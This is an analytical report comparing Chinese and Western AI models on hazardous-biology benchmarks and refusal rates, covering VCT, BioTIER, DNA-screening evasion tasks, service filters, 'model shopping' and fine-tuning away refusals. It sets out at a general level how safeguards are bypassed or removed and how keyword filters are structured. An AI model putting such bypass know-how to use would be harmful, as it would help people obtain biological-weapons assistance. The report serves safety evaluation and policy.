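| Model | VCT, text only | HPCT | MBCT | WMDP biology | WMDP chemistry |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human experts | 22.0% | 31.0% | 33.0% | – | – |
| Qwen3-Coder (Alibaba) | 25.7% | 33.2% | 38.5% | 83.2% | 65.9% |
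| Llama 4 Maverick (Meta) | 27.3% | 39.4% | 41.8% | 86.4% | 76.5% |
| gpt-oss-120b (OpenAI) | 40.7% | 48.1% | 47.4% | 86.3% | 73.3% |

Alibaba's Qwen3-Coder, the Chinese model, scored lowest of the three on every benchmark in the table. On the three SecureBio benchmarks it scored only slightly above the experts, while gpt-oss-120b scored well above them. The comparison is somewhat unfair to Qwen3-Coder, because it is a specialised coding model that answers without a reasoning stage, whereas gpt-oss-120b used its highest reasoning setting. Meta's 95% intervals for the VCT and HPCT scores also extend six to nine points either side, so the gap between Qwen3-Coder and Llama 4 Maverick could be due to chance.

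Meta also wrote two private benchmarks with outside specialists. These use low-risk organisms that behave like dangerous ones, so the questions can stay close to the real laboratory steps without being hazardous. Qwen3-Coder scored highest on the protocol development benchmark, with 51.0% against 50.3% for gpt-oss-120b and 46.0% for Llama 4 Maverick, but lowest of the three on the laboratory knowledge benchmark. All of these differences were within the margin of error.

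Qwen 3.8 Max scored 27 points higher than Qwen3-Coder on HPCT and 20 points higher on MBCT. Part of the gap comes from using different releases of the benchmarks and from comparing a coding model with a general one. But the scores of open-weight models have clearly risen fast, wherever the models come from. The lowest HPCT score among the 13 models from 2026, 48.3%, is about the same as the best score in Meta's comparison.

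### Closed American models

Reflection tested only open-weight models, so its results don't show how the newest Chinese models compare with the closed American models of 2026. But models were already outscoring experts more than a year before GLM-5.2 reached 56.4%. Justen (2025), in *LLMs outperform experts on challenging biology benchmarks*, tested 27 models released up to April 2025, running each one ten times on eight benchmarks. OpenAI's o3 scored about twice as high as expert virologists on the text-only part of VCT.

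TakeOverBench's *Biological weapons development*, a collection of published results, lists VCT scores of 44% for o3, 43% for Claude Opus 4.1 and 48% for Claude Opus 4.5, which Anthropic released in November 2025. GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro scored higher than all three, but the listed scores may include VCT's image questions, and a closed model's refusals can count as wrong answers. The comparison therefore shows that the Chinese models score in the same range, but not which country's models know more virology.

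Testers can reduce refusals if the developer cooperates. SecureBio assessed one pre-release model with its API's biological content filters turned off. The model was the best or among the best on SecureBio's knowledge benchmarks and beat every expert score. Scores obtained this way measure knowledge more closely, although turning off the filters does not undo the model's refusal training.

### Designing DNA sequences

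*ABC-Bench* tests whether a model can carry out a task rather than answer a question. The model works as an agent, so it can write and run code and take many steps before submitting a result. SecureBio's *How frontier AI models perform on viral DNA assembly tasks* compared agents with PhD biologists and found that the agents did best on well-documented tasks that mostly involve code. Their advantage shrank on tasks that required more biological creativity.

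Reflection used two of the three tasks. In one, the agent plans how a DNA sequence could be ordered in pieces and then joined, which is routine in ordinary research. In the other, the agent tries to get a sequence past the checks that DNA companies run on orders. Each task has only ten sequences, and every model attempted each sequence three times.

On the assembly task, GLM-5.2, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash and Inkling 1T succeeded in all their attempts. Beam ranked eleventh, succeeding in 23 of its 28 completed attempts (82.1%). The 95% Wilson intervals calculated here run from 64% to 92% for Beam and from 89% to 100% for a model with 30 successes in 30 attempts. Both intervals are too narrow, because they treat three attempts at one sequence as attempts at three different sequences. Eleven of the 13 models solved all ten sequences at least once, so the task hardly separates them.

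The screening task gives the best evidence that Chinese models might be ahead in something close to misuse. Kimi K3 led with an average score of 46.2%, against 27.9% for Beam, and at least seven of the eight Chinese models scored higher than Beam. Beam never refused, so refusals don't explain its low score. But its results varied a lot between attempts. When Reflection counted only each model's best attempt at each sequence, Beam scored 51.6% and rose to fifth, so someone who can try several times would find less difference between the models than the averages suggest. The evidence is also limited because an AI jury scored the attempts, nobody ordered any DNA, and the checks ran on the testers' own machines rather than a real company's.

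### Saturation and contamination

WMDP's biology part is saturated, meaning that most models score so highly that it can no longer distinguish between them. Even the 7-billion-parameter version of Qwen 2.5, which can run on a good laptop, beat the human experts by 13 points. The same model found the planted mistake in fewer than one in ten BioLP-Bench protocols. A high WMDP biology score is therefore very weak evidence of whether a model could help in a laboratory, and it doesn't set a Chinese model apart from others.

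Ho and Berg reviewed the three benchmarks that developers used most in 2025: VCT, WMDP and parts of LAB-Bench, the collection that includes ProtocolQA. They found that WMDP and the LAB-Bench parts were largely saturated, and they considered VCT much more informative. In *Interpreting Dual-Use Biology Benchmarks for Frontier AI*, Ellison, Lee and colleagues (2026) studied saturation question by question for the research organisation RAND, using item response theory, a statistical method that estimates how difficult each question is and how well it separates strong test-takers from weak ones. Many tasks no longer gave any information about the models, but a set of harder ones still did. Recent gains were concentrated in these harder tasks, which researchers also expect to matter most for real-world risk.

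This finding is some evidence that the high scores are meaningful. Models are still improving on the hard questions that matter, and an average over a whole benchmark can hide that improvement. A better comparison between Chinese and American models would use only the hard questions.

Contamination is a different problem. If a benchmark's questions and answers are in a model's training text, the model can remember the answers without understanding the subject. Anyone can download WMDP, so some of it may be in the training data of both Chinese and American models. This could inflate the American models' scores as well as GLM-5.3's chemistry score.

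Memorised answers probably don't account for most of the best Chinese models' lead over experts on four SecureBio benchmarks. SecureBio's *2025 in Review* describes WCB and MBCT as non-public, and Meta classes VCT and HPCT as private. The best Chinese scores on the four benchmarks run from 47.9% to 60.7%, against expert baselines of 14% to 33%.

The evidence on chemical weapons is much thinner. WMDP is the only chemistry benchmark that Reflection reports, and its comparison includes no test of practical chemistry like the one VCT provides for virology. Shanghai AI Lab also tested models on 675 questions about toxicity and chemical safety. R1 and Qwen3 32B both scored 44.9%, just behind o4-mini's 47.6%. None of these figures suggests that a Chinese model has special knowledge of chemical weapons, and they can't show much about whether any model could help someone make one.

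### From answering questions to working in a laboratory

Benchmark questions describe the problem well. In VCT, a virologist has already noticed what went wrong and written down the details that matter. A beginner in a lab may not know which details matter, or may not realise that anything has gone wrong. A model's score shows how well it answers a specialist's questions, but a beginner would often ask worse ones.

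VCT and LAB-Bench test factual knowledge and short tasks. According to *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026), which reports a randomised trial in a physical laboratory, researchers have rarely checked whether models that score well on these benchmarks help people do better laboratory work. Growing a virus can take weeks and depends on manual skill, equipment and materials, which a written question can't test.

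The benchmarks can also understate how much a model can help a user. Exact-match scoring gives no credit for a nearly right answer, which might still be enough to help a stuck experimenter continue. The knowledge questions allow one reply and no tools, while a real user can ask follow-up questions, describe a result and let the model search the web. In *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk*, Brent and McKelvey (2025) argue that weak benchmarks and overestimating the importance of hands-on skill have created false reassurance, and that existing models can already guide motivated users towards biological weapons. They propose benchmarks that cover the full sequence of tasks such a project requires.

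Their claim is about leading models from any country. If they are right, the strongest Chinese models pose the danger too, because those models have roughly the same knowledge as the leading models of 2025. Otherwise, a model could score 50% to 60% on VCT and HPCT and still be of little use to a beginner.

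## Would any capable open model have answered as freely?

The strongest Chinese models have about as much knowledge of hazardous biology as leading American models had in 2025, so the main argument for treating them as a special danger is how readily they answer. A common reply is that any competent open-weight model would have answered just as readily. The 2025 tests included too few open-weight comparison models and biology questions to settle this. Two larger comparisons from 2026 come closer. In them, most open-weight models, including Western ones, answered most hazardous biology requests, but three American ones refused more than 60%. One of those three, Beam, scores the same as DeepSeek V4 Pro on virology.

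### What BioTIER tests

Marshall and colleagues published BioTIER, SecureBio's refusal benchmark, in July 2026. Fifteen specialists with PhDs wrote its 542 prompts by hand, and each prompt had to pass three rounds of expert review. The prompts fall into three risk sets:

- Catastrophe Avoidance has 249 prompts on the narrow range of topics that could contribute to mass harm, such as getting around the controls on dangerous pathogens. Marshall and colleagues think models should refuse these for all general users.
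- Biomedical Dual-Use has 149 prompts on research methods that have legitimate uses but could also serve an attacker. Models should refuse these for the general public and answer them for verified researchers.
- Related Biology has 144 harmless prompts, including safe questions on sensitive subjects. One asks how to tell antibodies produced by a vaccine from those produced by an infection. Models should always answer these.

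Catastrophe Avoidance and Biomedical Dual-Use together make up the 398 prompts that a model should refuse. The prompts range from one-line questions to several paragraphs of background, and from academic to casual in tone. This variety makes it harder for a model to do well just by reacting to alarming words.

Marshall and colleagues tested 52 models from ten developers between April and June 2026, mostly at each model's highest reasoning setting. They sent every prompt ten times, as a single message with no tools. They counted any request blocked by the developer's service as a refusal. For the rest, three small models (GPT-4.1 mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Haiku 4.5) voted on whether the reply contained the substance of what the user had asked for, but not on whether it was accurate. The three models agreed on about 96% of replies.

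A low score doesn't mean a model will help with a weapon in every case it answers. More than a third of the 398 prompts are dual-use questions, which a model ought to answer for a virologist with a good reason to ask. The prompts are all about biology, including toxins, so there is no comparison of this size for chemical weapons. The 52 models also don't include DeepSeek R1 or Qwen 2.5, the models behind the 2025 results.

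### Where the Chinese models fall

Marshall and colleagues give exact average refusal rates for many models, but only a range for Llama 3.3, DeepSeek V4 Pro and the Qwen and Kimi models. One of their supplementary tables allows a closer estimate. For each model, it gives the share of all answered hazardous prompts that came from one 12-prompt theme. Llama 3.3 answered all 12, and they made up 3.40% of its total. It therefore answered 12 / 0.0340, or 353 prompts, and refused the other 45. The same calculation gives 379 answered prompts for DeepSeek-V3.1, which matches the number they report.

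A prompt counts as refused only if the model refuses it in at least seven of the ten runs. For models in the middle of the range, this gives a figure about four to six percentage points below the average refusal rate.

| Model | Developer's country | Weights | Average refusal rate | Prompts refused in at least 7 of 10 runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | China | Open | 5.6% | 19 (5%) |
| Three Mistral models | France | Mixed | 9.1% to 10.2% | 34 to 39 (9% to 10%) |
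| Gemini 2.5 Pro | US | Closed | About 9% to 12% | 45 (11%) |
| Llama 3.3 70B | US | Open | Under 30% | 45 (11%) |
| Kimi K2.5 | China | Open | Under 30% | 55 (14%) |
| Qwen3 235B Thinking | China | Open | Under 30% | 61 (15%) |
| Kimi K2.6 | China | Open | Under 30% | 74 (19%) |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | China | Open | Under 30% | 76 (19%) |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | US | Closed | 28.1% | 97 (24%) |
| Qwen3.7 Max | China | Closed | 30% to 50% | 101 (25%) |
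| Qwen3.5 397B | China | Open | 30% to 50% | 106 (27%) |
| GLM 5.2 | China | Open | 33.4% | 114 (29%) |
| gpt-oss-20B | US | Open | 37.1% | 129 (32%) |
| gpt-oss-120B | US | Open | 47.1% | 164 (41%) |
| GPT-5 | US | Closed | 73.4% | 286 (72%) |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | US | Closed | 96.4% | 384 (96%) |

DeepSeek-V3.1 refused less than any other model in the study. It reliably refused only 19 prompts, ten of which all 52 models refused. The models that refused least after it were Western. Mistral's three models, Google's Gemini 2.5 models and Meta's Llama 3.3 all refused about a tenth of the prompts, and every Chinese model except DeepSeek-V3.1 refused more than that.

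On some hazardous topics, nearly all the models answered. In the 12-prompt theme used in the arithmetic above, which Marshall and colleagues don't name for safety reasons, 36 of the 52 models answered every prompt, and even Claude Sonnet 4.6 answered six.

A model that refuses few prompts can still refuse the wrong ones. Kimi K2.5 answered most of the hazardous prompts, yet it was among a few models that refused between 2% and 5% of the harmless ones. DeepSeek-V3.1 answered nearly all of the harmless prompts, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 answered only 76.3%.

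SecureBio's *Measuring Biosecurity Safeguard Effectiveness with BioTIER* reports that even the most cautious open-weight model refused less than half of the hazardous prompts that specialists wanted models to refuse. Open-weight models from every country answered most of these prompts, so the common reply that any capable open model would have answered as freely looks nearly right.

### Newer open models that refuse

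Reflection got a different result when it ran BioTIER on the 13 open-weight models described in the previous section. Meta's Muse Glimmer refused 77.1% of the 398 hazardous prompts, Beam refused 64.6% and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B refused 61.3%. The other ten, which were the eight Chinese models and two Western ones (Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Ultra and Inkling 1T), each refused 35.9% or less.

The claim that any competent open model would have answered is a good description of what usually happens. The best example is Inkling 1T, which ranked second of the 13 on VCT but refused at most 35.9% of the hazardous prompts, so someone who wanted a knowledgeable, permissive open model would not have needed a Chinese one.

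Capable open models can refuse hazardous prompts and still be useful for ordinary ones. In Marshall and colleagues' test, Muse Glimmer refused more of the hazardous prompts than GPT-5 did and still answered at least 97.7% of the harmless ones. Beam answered 97.2% of the harmless prompts, refusing about four of 144. However, Beam refused slightly more of the dual-use prompts (67.3%) than of the catastrophe prompts (62.9%), so its refusals don't closely match how dangerous the prompts are.

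### Why gpt-oss-120B has two scores

The model gpt-oss-120B refused 47.1% of the hazardous prompts in Marshall and colleagues' test and 61.3% in Reflection's. Chance can't explain this 14-point gap. Both teams used the same 398 prompts from the March 2026 version of the benchmark, so the only random variation is in how the model replies on each attempt. With three runs per prompt, as in Reflection's test, that variation adds a standard error of at most about 1.5 points.

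The procedures differed in at least two ways that could matter. Reflection used a different jury of Kimi K2.6, GLM-5.2 and gpt-oss-120B itself. When a model returned a blank reply, Marshall and colleagues scored its reasoning trace (the working-out that some models produce before answering) if there was one, whereas Reflection counted any completed request that returned no content as a refusal. A model that worked through a hazardous request in its reasoning and then returned a blank reply would therefore count as answering in one test and refusing in the other.

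GLM-5.2 gives a partial check. Its refusal rate rose from 33.4% in the first test to at most 35.9% in the second, and a jury that was stricter about everything would probably have raised it further. GLM-5.2 also sat on Reflection's jury, so serving on it doesn't seem to raise a model's own refusal rate by much. The remaining explanations are blank replies, the way the new jury read the kind of partial answer that gpt-oss-120B tends to give, and differences between the services that hosted the model. Reflection doesn't explain the gap, and the published figures can't separate these possibilities.

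### Same knowledge, different refusals

A fair test of whether refusals depend on knowledge has to compare two models that know about the same amount. Beam and DeepSeek V4 Pro come close to that. Both are open-weight models from 2026, and Reflection tested them with the same prompts, settings and jury.

| Test | Beam | DeepSeek V4 Pro |
|---|---|---|
| VCT, text only | 52.0% | 52.0% |
| World-Class Biology | 37.9% | 38.2% |
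| Hazardous BioTIER prompts refused | 64.6% | 35.9% or less |
| Harmless BioTIER prompts answered | 97.2% | 97.7% or more |

The refusal rates differ by at least 28.7 percentage points, so DeepSeek V4 Pro answered the equivalent of at least 114 more of the 398 hazardous prompts. The models' knowledge scores differ by at most 0.3 points. The two knowledge benchmarks have only about 100 questions each, so the models' actual knowledge could differ by several points. But a small difference in virology knowledge would not explain such a large difference in willingness to answer.

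Reflection built Beam and had an interest in showing that it refuses well. The gpt-oss-120B result also suggests that Reflection's procedure can produce higher refusal rates than Marshall and colleagues' does. If the procedure inflated Beam's rate by the same 14 points, Beam would have refused about 50% of the prompts in the original test, where DeepSeek V4 Pro refused less than 30%. The gap would shrink but still be more than 20 points.

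DeepSeek V4 Pro and Beam match on knowledge but differ on some practical tasks. Reflection found that, on the DNA-screening task in *ABC-Bench*, DeepSeek V4 Pro nearly always used an approach covered by the scoring rubric, while Beam often proposed approaches that earned little or no credit. DeepSeek V4 Pro may therefore be more useful to someone with bad intentions, even apart from any difference in refusals.

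Tests by the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) allow a rougher comparison with closed models. CAISI (2026) evaluated DeepSeek V4 Pro on cyber tasks, software engineering, natural sciences, abstract reasoning and mathematics, and judged it about as capable overall as GPT-5, which refused 73.4% of BioTIER's hazardous prompts. On CAISI's two science benchmarks, DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 74% and 90%, against 72% and 91% for Claude Opus 4.6, which refused 94.1% of the hazardous prompts. These pairs are much less closely matched than Beam and DeepSeek V4 Pro, because Opus 4.6 was well ahead of DeepSeek V4 Pro on several of the other tests and the science benchmarks mix biology with physics and chemistry. CAISI also did not test refusals or weapons knowledge. The comparison still supports the conclusion that models of similar ability can refuse hazardous requests at very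 different rates.

If capability doesn't determine how much a model refuses, the obvious other explanations are the developer's country, whether the weights are open, the model's generation and the developer's own choices.

### The developer's country

None of the Chinese models had an average refusal rate above 35.9% in either test, except possibly Qwen3.5 397B and Qwen3.7 Max, for which Marshall and colleagues give only a range of 30% to 50%. Both models reliably refused slightly fewer prompts than GLM 5.2, so their averages are probably close to its 33.4%. The three models that refused most in Reflection's test are all American. If origin made no difference, the top three of the 13 models would all be non-Chinese about 3.5% of the time (10 of the 286 possible combinations).

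Among the open-weight models of 2026, a Chinese model will probably answer most hazardous prompts, but Western models vary too widely for their origin to predict much. Their refusal rates ranged from 9.1% to 96.4% in Marshall and colleagues' test, and in Reflection's test, Nemotron 3 Ultra and Inkling 1T fell in the same low-refusal group as the Chinese models.

Weidener and colleagues compared how often eleven American models and six from Chinese developers refused their protein-design requests, and found no significant difference (p = 0.393). If country made no difference, a gap at least as large as theirs would turn up in about 39% of such comparisons. They left the one European model, from Mistral, out of the comparison because a single model can't represent a region.

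This is weak evidence that country doesn't matter. With 17 models, the test could easily miss a real difference, and the American models split into two groups, with some refusing a great deal and others almost nothing. The Chinese side also includes a strange outlier. The live results table from Applied Scientific Intelligence, the company where Weidener works, gives these overall refusal rates:

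| Model | Developer's country | Overall refusal rate |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek R1 | China | 0% |
| Amazon Nova Pro | US | 0% |
| Gemini Flash Lite | US | 1% |
| Qwen3 Next 80B | China | 5% |
| MiniMax M2.7 | China | 9% |
| GPT-5.5 | US | 66% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | US | 91% |
| Kimi K2.6 | China | 95% |

Kimi K2.6 refused more than the Claude models, although it reliably refused only 19% of BioTIER's hazardous prompts. It also refused 91% of requests about harmless human proteins, so it barely distinguished safe from dangerous targets. Weidener and colleagues told every model to answer as completely as possible, which should have made refusals less likely. A technical problem or a filter at the hosting service might explain the result, but nothing published confirms either. Without Kimi K2.6's score, which may be an artefact, the figures for Chinese models in the table are all below 10%, close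 to those of the most permissive American models.

### Open weights

Open-weight models filled the lower half of Marshall and colleagues' ranking, which makes openness look like the cause. Several comparisons count against this.

Many closed models refused just as little. The Gemini 2.5 models refused about 9% to 12% of the hazardous prompts, OpenAI's GPT-4 series about 11% to 26% and Claude Sonnet 4 28.1%. Pairs from the same developer are also close. OpenAI's open gpt-oss-120B refused 47.1% and its closed GPT-5 mini refused 46.9%. Alibaba's open Qwen3.5 397B reliably refused 106 prompts and its closed Qwen3.7 Max refused 101. (Marshall and colleagues list Qwen3.7 Max as open-weight, but it is one of the Max models that Alibaba kept closed.)

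Not every capable open model would have answered as freely. In Reflection's results, three open models, Muse Glimmer, Beam and gpt-oss-120B, each refused more than 60% of the time. Developers can train open-weight models to refuse.

Releasing a model's weights takes away one safeguard, the filters a developer can run on its own service to block a request before or after the model handles it. The closed models at the top of the ranking can combine these filters with refusal training. Weidener and colleagues found that 99.8% of the refusals from Claude models carried the same safety-policy code, and concluded that the refusals come mainly from Anthropic's service rather than from the model evaluating each request. BioTIER counts a blocked request as a refusal, so differences between services account for part of the gap between Claude Sonnet 4.6, at 96.4%, and the best open models. The fair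 standard for what a Chinese developer could achieve in an open model is therefore the 77.1% reached by Muse Glimmer, a Meta model that anyone can download.

### Model generation

Newer models often refuse more than older ones from the same developer. Marshall and colleagues found that refusal rates for Google's Gemini models rose from about 9–12% in the 2.5 series to about 45–54% in the 3 series, and that OpenAI's rose from about 11–26% in the GPT-4 series to about 47–73% in the GPT-5 series. Refusals by the Chinese models also rose, but by less. The number of prompts reliably refused rose from 19 with DeepSeek's V3.1 to 76 with V4 Pro, from 55 with Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 to 74 with K2.6, and from 61 with Alibaba's Qwen3 to 106 with Qwen3.5.

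Newer models don't always refuse more, though. Mistral's models stayed at about 9% to 10% in every version tested. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B, from 2025, refused more in Reflection's test than newer models such as Kimi K3, GLM-5.3, Qwen 3.8 Max, Nemotron 3 Ultra and Inkling 1T. Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Opus 4 together in May 2025, but Sonnet 4 reliably refused 97 of the 398 prompts, while Opus 4 refused 360.

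A model's generation still matters for judging the alarm of early 2025, because many of R1's Western contemporaries were permissive. Llama 3.3 reliably refused 11% of BioTIER's hazardous prompts and GPT-4o refused 22%. OpenAI's o1 refused 65%, but Marshall and colleagues tested it in April 2026, and OpenAI may have added filters to its service by then. Among open-weight models, Llama 3.1 405B was much safer than R1 on FORTRESS, though not under Cisco's automated attack. Most open models in early 2025 would have answered like R1, but not all of them would have done so, at least for requests that came without a determined attack.

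### The developer's choice

The remaining explanation is that models refuse hazardous biology requests when their developers decide they should. It fits the results better than the others, but that alone proves little, because developer choice could explain any pattern of refusal rates after the fact. Supporting it requires separate evidence that a developer made such a decision and that refusals followed.

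The clearest case is Anthropic, which applied its ASL-3 protections, a stricter set of safeguards for models that might help someone build a biological or chemical weapon, to Claude Opus 4 but not to Claude Sonnet 4. It released both models at the same time, and neither has open weights. Opus 4 reliably refused 90% of the hazardous prompts and Sonnet 4 refused 24%. Marshall and colleagues attribute the difference to the ASL-3 protections.

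Beam is the best-documented open-weight case. Reflection trained a separate version of the model to behave safely, then combined what it had learned with the version trained for coding and reasoning. Safety examples made up 1.6% of the safety version's instruction data, and safety tasks made up 5% of its reinforcement learning. In each round of building the instruction data, Reflection looked for prompts that got a harmful answer or a needless refusal and added them to the next round. These shares are small, but they leave out the work of writing the policy, buying attack data from outside companies and testing the results.

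On Reflection's own general safety test, reinforcement learning raised the safety version's refusals of harmful requests by 8.3% and lowered its willingness to answer harmless ones by 10.5%. Combining the two versions then recovered most of the lost willingness but lost about half of the gain in refusals. With the same data and method, a 501-billion-parameter version refused about half as many harmless requests as a 100-billion-parameter one, while its score on harmful requests was only 3.1% lower. DeepSeek, Alibaba, Moonshot and Z.ai all build models large enough for this kind of training, so model size is unlikely to be what stops them.

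Weidener and colleagues' statistics also suggest that the developer matters. The odds of refusal were 21 times as high for requests sent to Claude models through Anthropic's service as for requests to other models. If other models refused 20% of requests, for example, the Claude models would refuse about 84%. The estimate is uncertain because it rests on four Claude models, and the wider of their two intervals runs from about 6 to 78 times. It also compares Anthropic with everyone else, so it shows that Anthropic stands out but doesn't explain differences among the other developers.

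The Chinese developers have left no comparable record of a decision. Their low refusal rates could reflect a deliberate policy of openness, a lack of attention to biology or a shortage of specialists to write the training data. The developer's country might also matter indirectly, because none of the categories that Zhang and colleagues took from the Chinese government standard covers biological or chemical weapons. If developers train their models mainly on the subjects that regulators check, Chinese models would have similar gaps. Nationality would then be a cause of the choice rather than a rival explanation for it. But this can't be the only route to a permissive model, because Mistral, Nvidia and the makers of Inkling 1T have similar refusal rates without that standard.

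## How much do refusals count once a model can be downloaded?

Beam refuses far more hazardous biology requests than DeepSeek V4 Pro, but both are open-weight models, so this difference holds only if users don't modify them. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins et al., 2025) showed with OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b that a skilled user can alter an open model until it almost never refuses, with little loss of ability. If Beam and DeepSeek V4 Pro were altered this way, both would almost never refuse, and their virology scores would be the same.

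On this argument, an open model's refusal rate describes only how it responds to people who don't alter it. A determined attacker can get any capable open model to answer. Missing refusals are then a weak reason to fear Chinese models in particular, and Beam's refusals are an equally weak reason to trust Beam. Developers can't fix this after release either. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) acknowledges that the company can't add protections or revoke access once the models are released.

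### Trained refusals and service filters

A downloaded model keeps its trained refusals until someone removes them, but it does not include the filters that the company runs on its own servers.

Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro shows how much a filter can raise refusals. It refused 45.5% of BioTIER's hazardous prompts in May 2026 and 73.5% on 2 July, when Marshall and colleagues repeated the test with the same prompts and grading. Almost all of the July refusals came from Google's service, compared with none in May. The score on harmless prompts moved by no more than about two percentage points. Gemini is a closed model, so every user got the new safeguard at once. If its weights had been public, copies downloaded in May would presumably still refuse only about 45% of the hazardous prompts.

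Companies can also loosen hosted safeguards. Over the same weeks, refusals by OpenAI's GPT-5.5 fell from 67.2% to 52.3% and those by xAI's Grok 4.20 fell from 80.2% to 68.0%, while Claude Opus 4.8 stayed at about 95%. A refusal rate for a hosted model is therefore only reliable for the date of the test. The protection a user meets also depends on how they reach the model:

| Route to the model | Trained refusals | Service filters |
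|---|---|---|
| The developer's own app or programming interface | Yes | If the developer runs them |
| Another company's service running the open weights | Yes, unless that company altered the model | If that company adds its own |
| A downloaded copy, unaltered | Yes | None |
| A downloaded copy that someone has altered | Few or none | None |

### DeepSeek's own filter

DeepSeek runs a two-stage filter on its service, according to the safety report in its paper *DeepSeek-R1* (2025). The system first checks each user's message against a list of keywords. If a word matches, the system sends the conversation to another DeepSeek model, V3, with eleven safety rules, and uses V3's output to decide whether to retract the conversation. One rule forbids advice on making dangerous items, including weapons and "controlled biochemicals". DeepSeek had therefore at least considered the subject, even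 though R1 itself seldom refused such questions.

DeepSeek tested R1 with and without the filter on 1,120 questions in Chinese and English, with OpenAI's GPT-4o as the judge.

| Model | Unsafe answers | Unsafe answers when DeepSeek disguised the requests |
|---|---|---|
| R1 without the filter | 25.2% | 85.9% |
| R1 with the filter | 8.5% | 4.3% |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 13.8% | 29.7% |
| GPT-4o | 22.0% | 30.4% |
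| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 10.7% | 26.2% |
| OpenAI o1 | 9.0% | 12.1% |

Without its filter, R1 was the least safe of these models, by a wide margin when the requests were disguised. With the filter, it was about as safe as the American models on plain requests and safer than all of them on disguised ones, partly because R1's service rejected 87.3% of the disguised requests. Cisco's automated attack succeeded against R1 every time, which is much closer to the result without the filter. This suggests, but doesn't prove, that Cisco tested R1 without this filter.

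The figures need some caution because DeepSeek wrote the questions and tested its own product. It published no separate result for biological or chemical weapons, so the filter's effect on those requests is unknown. That effect depends partly on whether the keyword list covers the right terms. DeepSeek also collected some of the comparison scores in its safety report in April 2025, after the first alarming tests, and the filter it measured may not be the one that ran in January.

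DeepSeek acknowledges the main limitation, that locally deployed copies lack the filter, and advises companies that build services on its models to add something similar. OpenAI gives much the same advice to companies that use gpt-oss, but neither developer can enforce it.

### Whom refusals still stop

The usual reply is that most people never alter a model. Many who ask a dangerous question are curious, angry or acting on impulse, and a refusal may be enough to stop them. Most people probably also use hosted versions, because the strongest open models are too large for home computers. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b fits on a single specialised graphics card with 80 gigabytes of memory. R1 has almost six times as many parameters (671 billion), so it would need several such cards even if compressed to the same degree. Models that run on a good laptop, such as the smallest Qwen 2.5, contain much less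 knowledge.

The hardware and skill needed to remove a model's refusals are an obstacle, but a smaller one than they seem. People can rent the hardware, and Wallace and colleagues note that others have already published altered versions of many open models, so a user who finds one doesn't need the skill to make it.

How much refusals count depends on what the attacker is trying to do. Someone who plans to grow a dangerous virus must obtain materials and do weeks of laboratory work. Finding a model that doesn't refuse would be a small part of that effort, so refusals would rarely decide the outcome. Someone who wants to poison a person they know may act within days and give up easily, so refusals probably matter much more there, although the possible harm is far smaller. The argument that refusals count for little because they can be removed is therefore strongest for the catastrophic attacks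 that worry biosecurity specialists most.

### Asking several models

An attacker doesn't have to alter anything if another model will answer. Marshall and colleagues call this "model shopping", and they used their BioTIER results to work out how much a person could get by giving several models the same prompts. The seven-in-ten rule for counting refusals applies here too.

| Models available to the user | Hazardous prompts answered by at least one (of 398) |
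|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.1 alone | 379 (95.2%) |
| Two permissive models | 384 (96.5%) |
| Six models | 388 (97.5%) |
| All 52 models | 388 (97.5%) |

The other ten prompts are the ones that every model refused. Shopping around adds very little, because one permissive model already answers nearly everything.

This greatly reduces the value of any one developer's refusals. If Anthropic removed every safeguard from its Claude models, a person with access to all 52 models would get answers to at most ten more prompts. If DeepSeek-V3.1 started refusing everything, the Mistral models, which refused only about a tenth of the prompts, would still answer most of what DeepSeek-V3.1 answers now.

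Most of the hazardous prompts still got an answer when the open models were left out. Marshall and colleagues also combined the July results of Claude Opus 4.8, Gemini 3.1 Pro, GPT-5.5 and Grok 4.20, all closed American models. About 60% of the hazardous prompts got an answer from at least one of the four, and the total would be the same without Claude.

These counts give right and wrong answers equal weight. If Claude can give better answers than DeepSeek-V3.1, its refusals still withhold something useful until a permissive model catches up. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) puts the gap between open and closed models at six to twelve months, and Marshall and colleagues cite a 2026 Epoch AI estimate of four months. Refusals by the strongest closed models still delay access to better answers, but for less time than they used to.

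Marshall and colleagues conclude that developers need a shared minimum standard, since users gain nothing by switching models if every capable model refuses the same requests. They also warn that uniform safeguards could share weaknesses. Such a standard would help against people who use models as released, but it would not stop those who modify open models.

### Leaving the material out of training

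A more durable remedy for open models is to remove the dangerous material from their pretraining text, so that a user who disables the refusals gets a model that has learned little of it. Marshall and colleagues recommend this for their highest-risk category of information.

*Deep Ignorance* is the most direct test of the idea for biology. O'Brien and colleagues, at the research group EleutherAI, the UK AI Security Institute and the University of Oxford, trained several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch. The training text for each model was about 550 billion tokens (word fragments) long, but for some models it was filtered first.

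The filter worked in two steps. A program flagged documents containing at least two terms from a list associated with hazardous biology. A small classifier, trained partly on examples labelled by experts, then classified each flagged document as hazardous or not. The stricter version skipped the classifier and discarded every flagged document, which removed 8.4% of the main training documents. The filtering used less than 1% of the computing power needed for training.

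They tested the models on questions from WMDP's biology part, after removing those that a model could guess without knowing the subject. Always choosing the longest answer gets 46% of the original questions right, compared with 25% for random guessing. This is another reason to distrust high WMDP scores, including those of Chinese models.

- **Knowledge:** On questions without a visible list of options, the filtered models did no better than chance.
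- **General ability:** The researchers saw no loss on unrelated subjects.
- **Durability:** The filtered models still resisted after 10,000 steps of further training on about 300 million tokens of relevant biology text. This was more than ten times what the best safeguards added after pretraining could withstand.

The study has considerable limits. The models were small and weaker than other open models of their size, and the researchers stopped training once the unfiltered one passed 50% on WMDP. It is uncertain whether filtering works as well on a model a hundred times larger that can reason its way to missing facts. The filtered models could also use hazardous information in the prompt, for example from a web search, and no defence the researchers tried withstood every combination of attacks. The researchers point out that a person with a search tool could find such information without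 the model.

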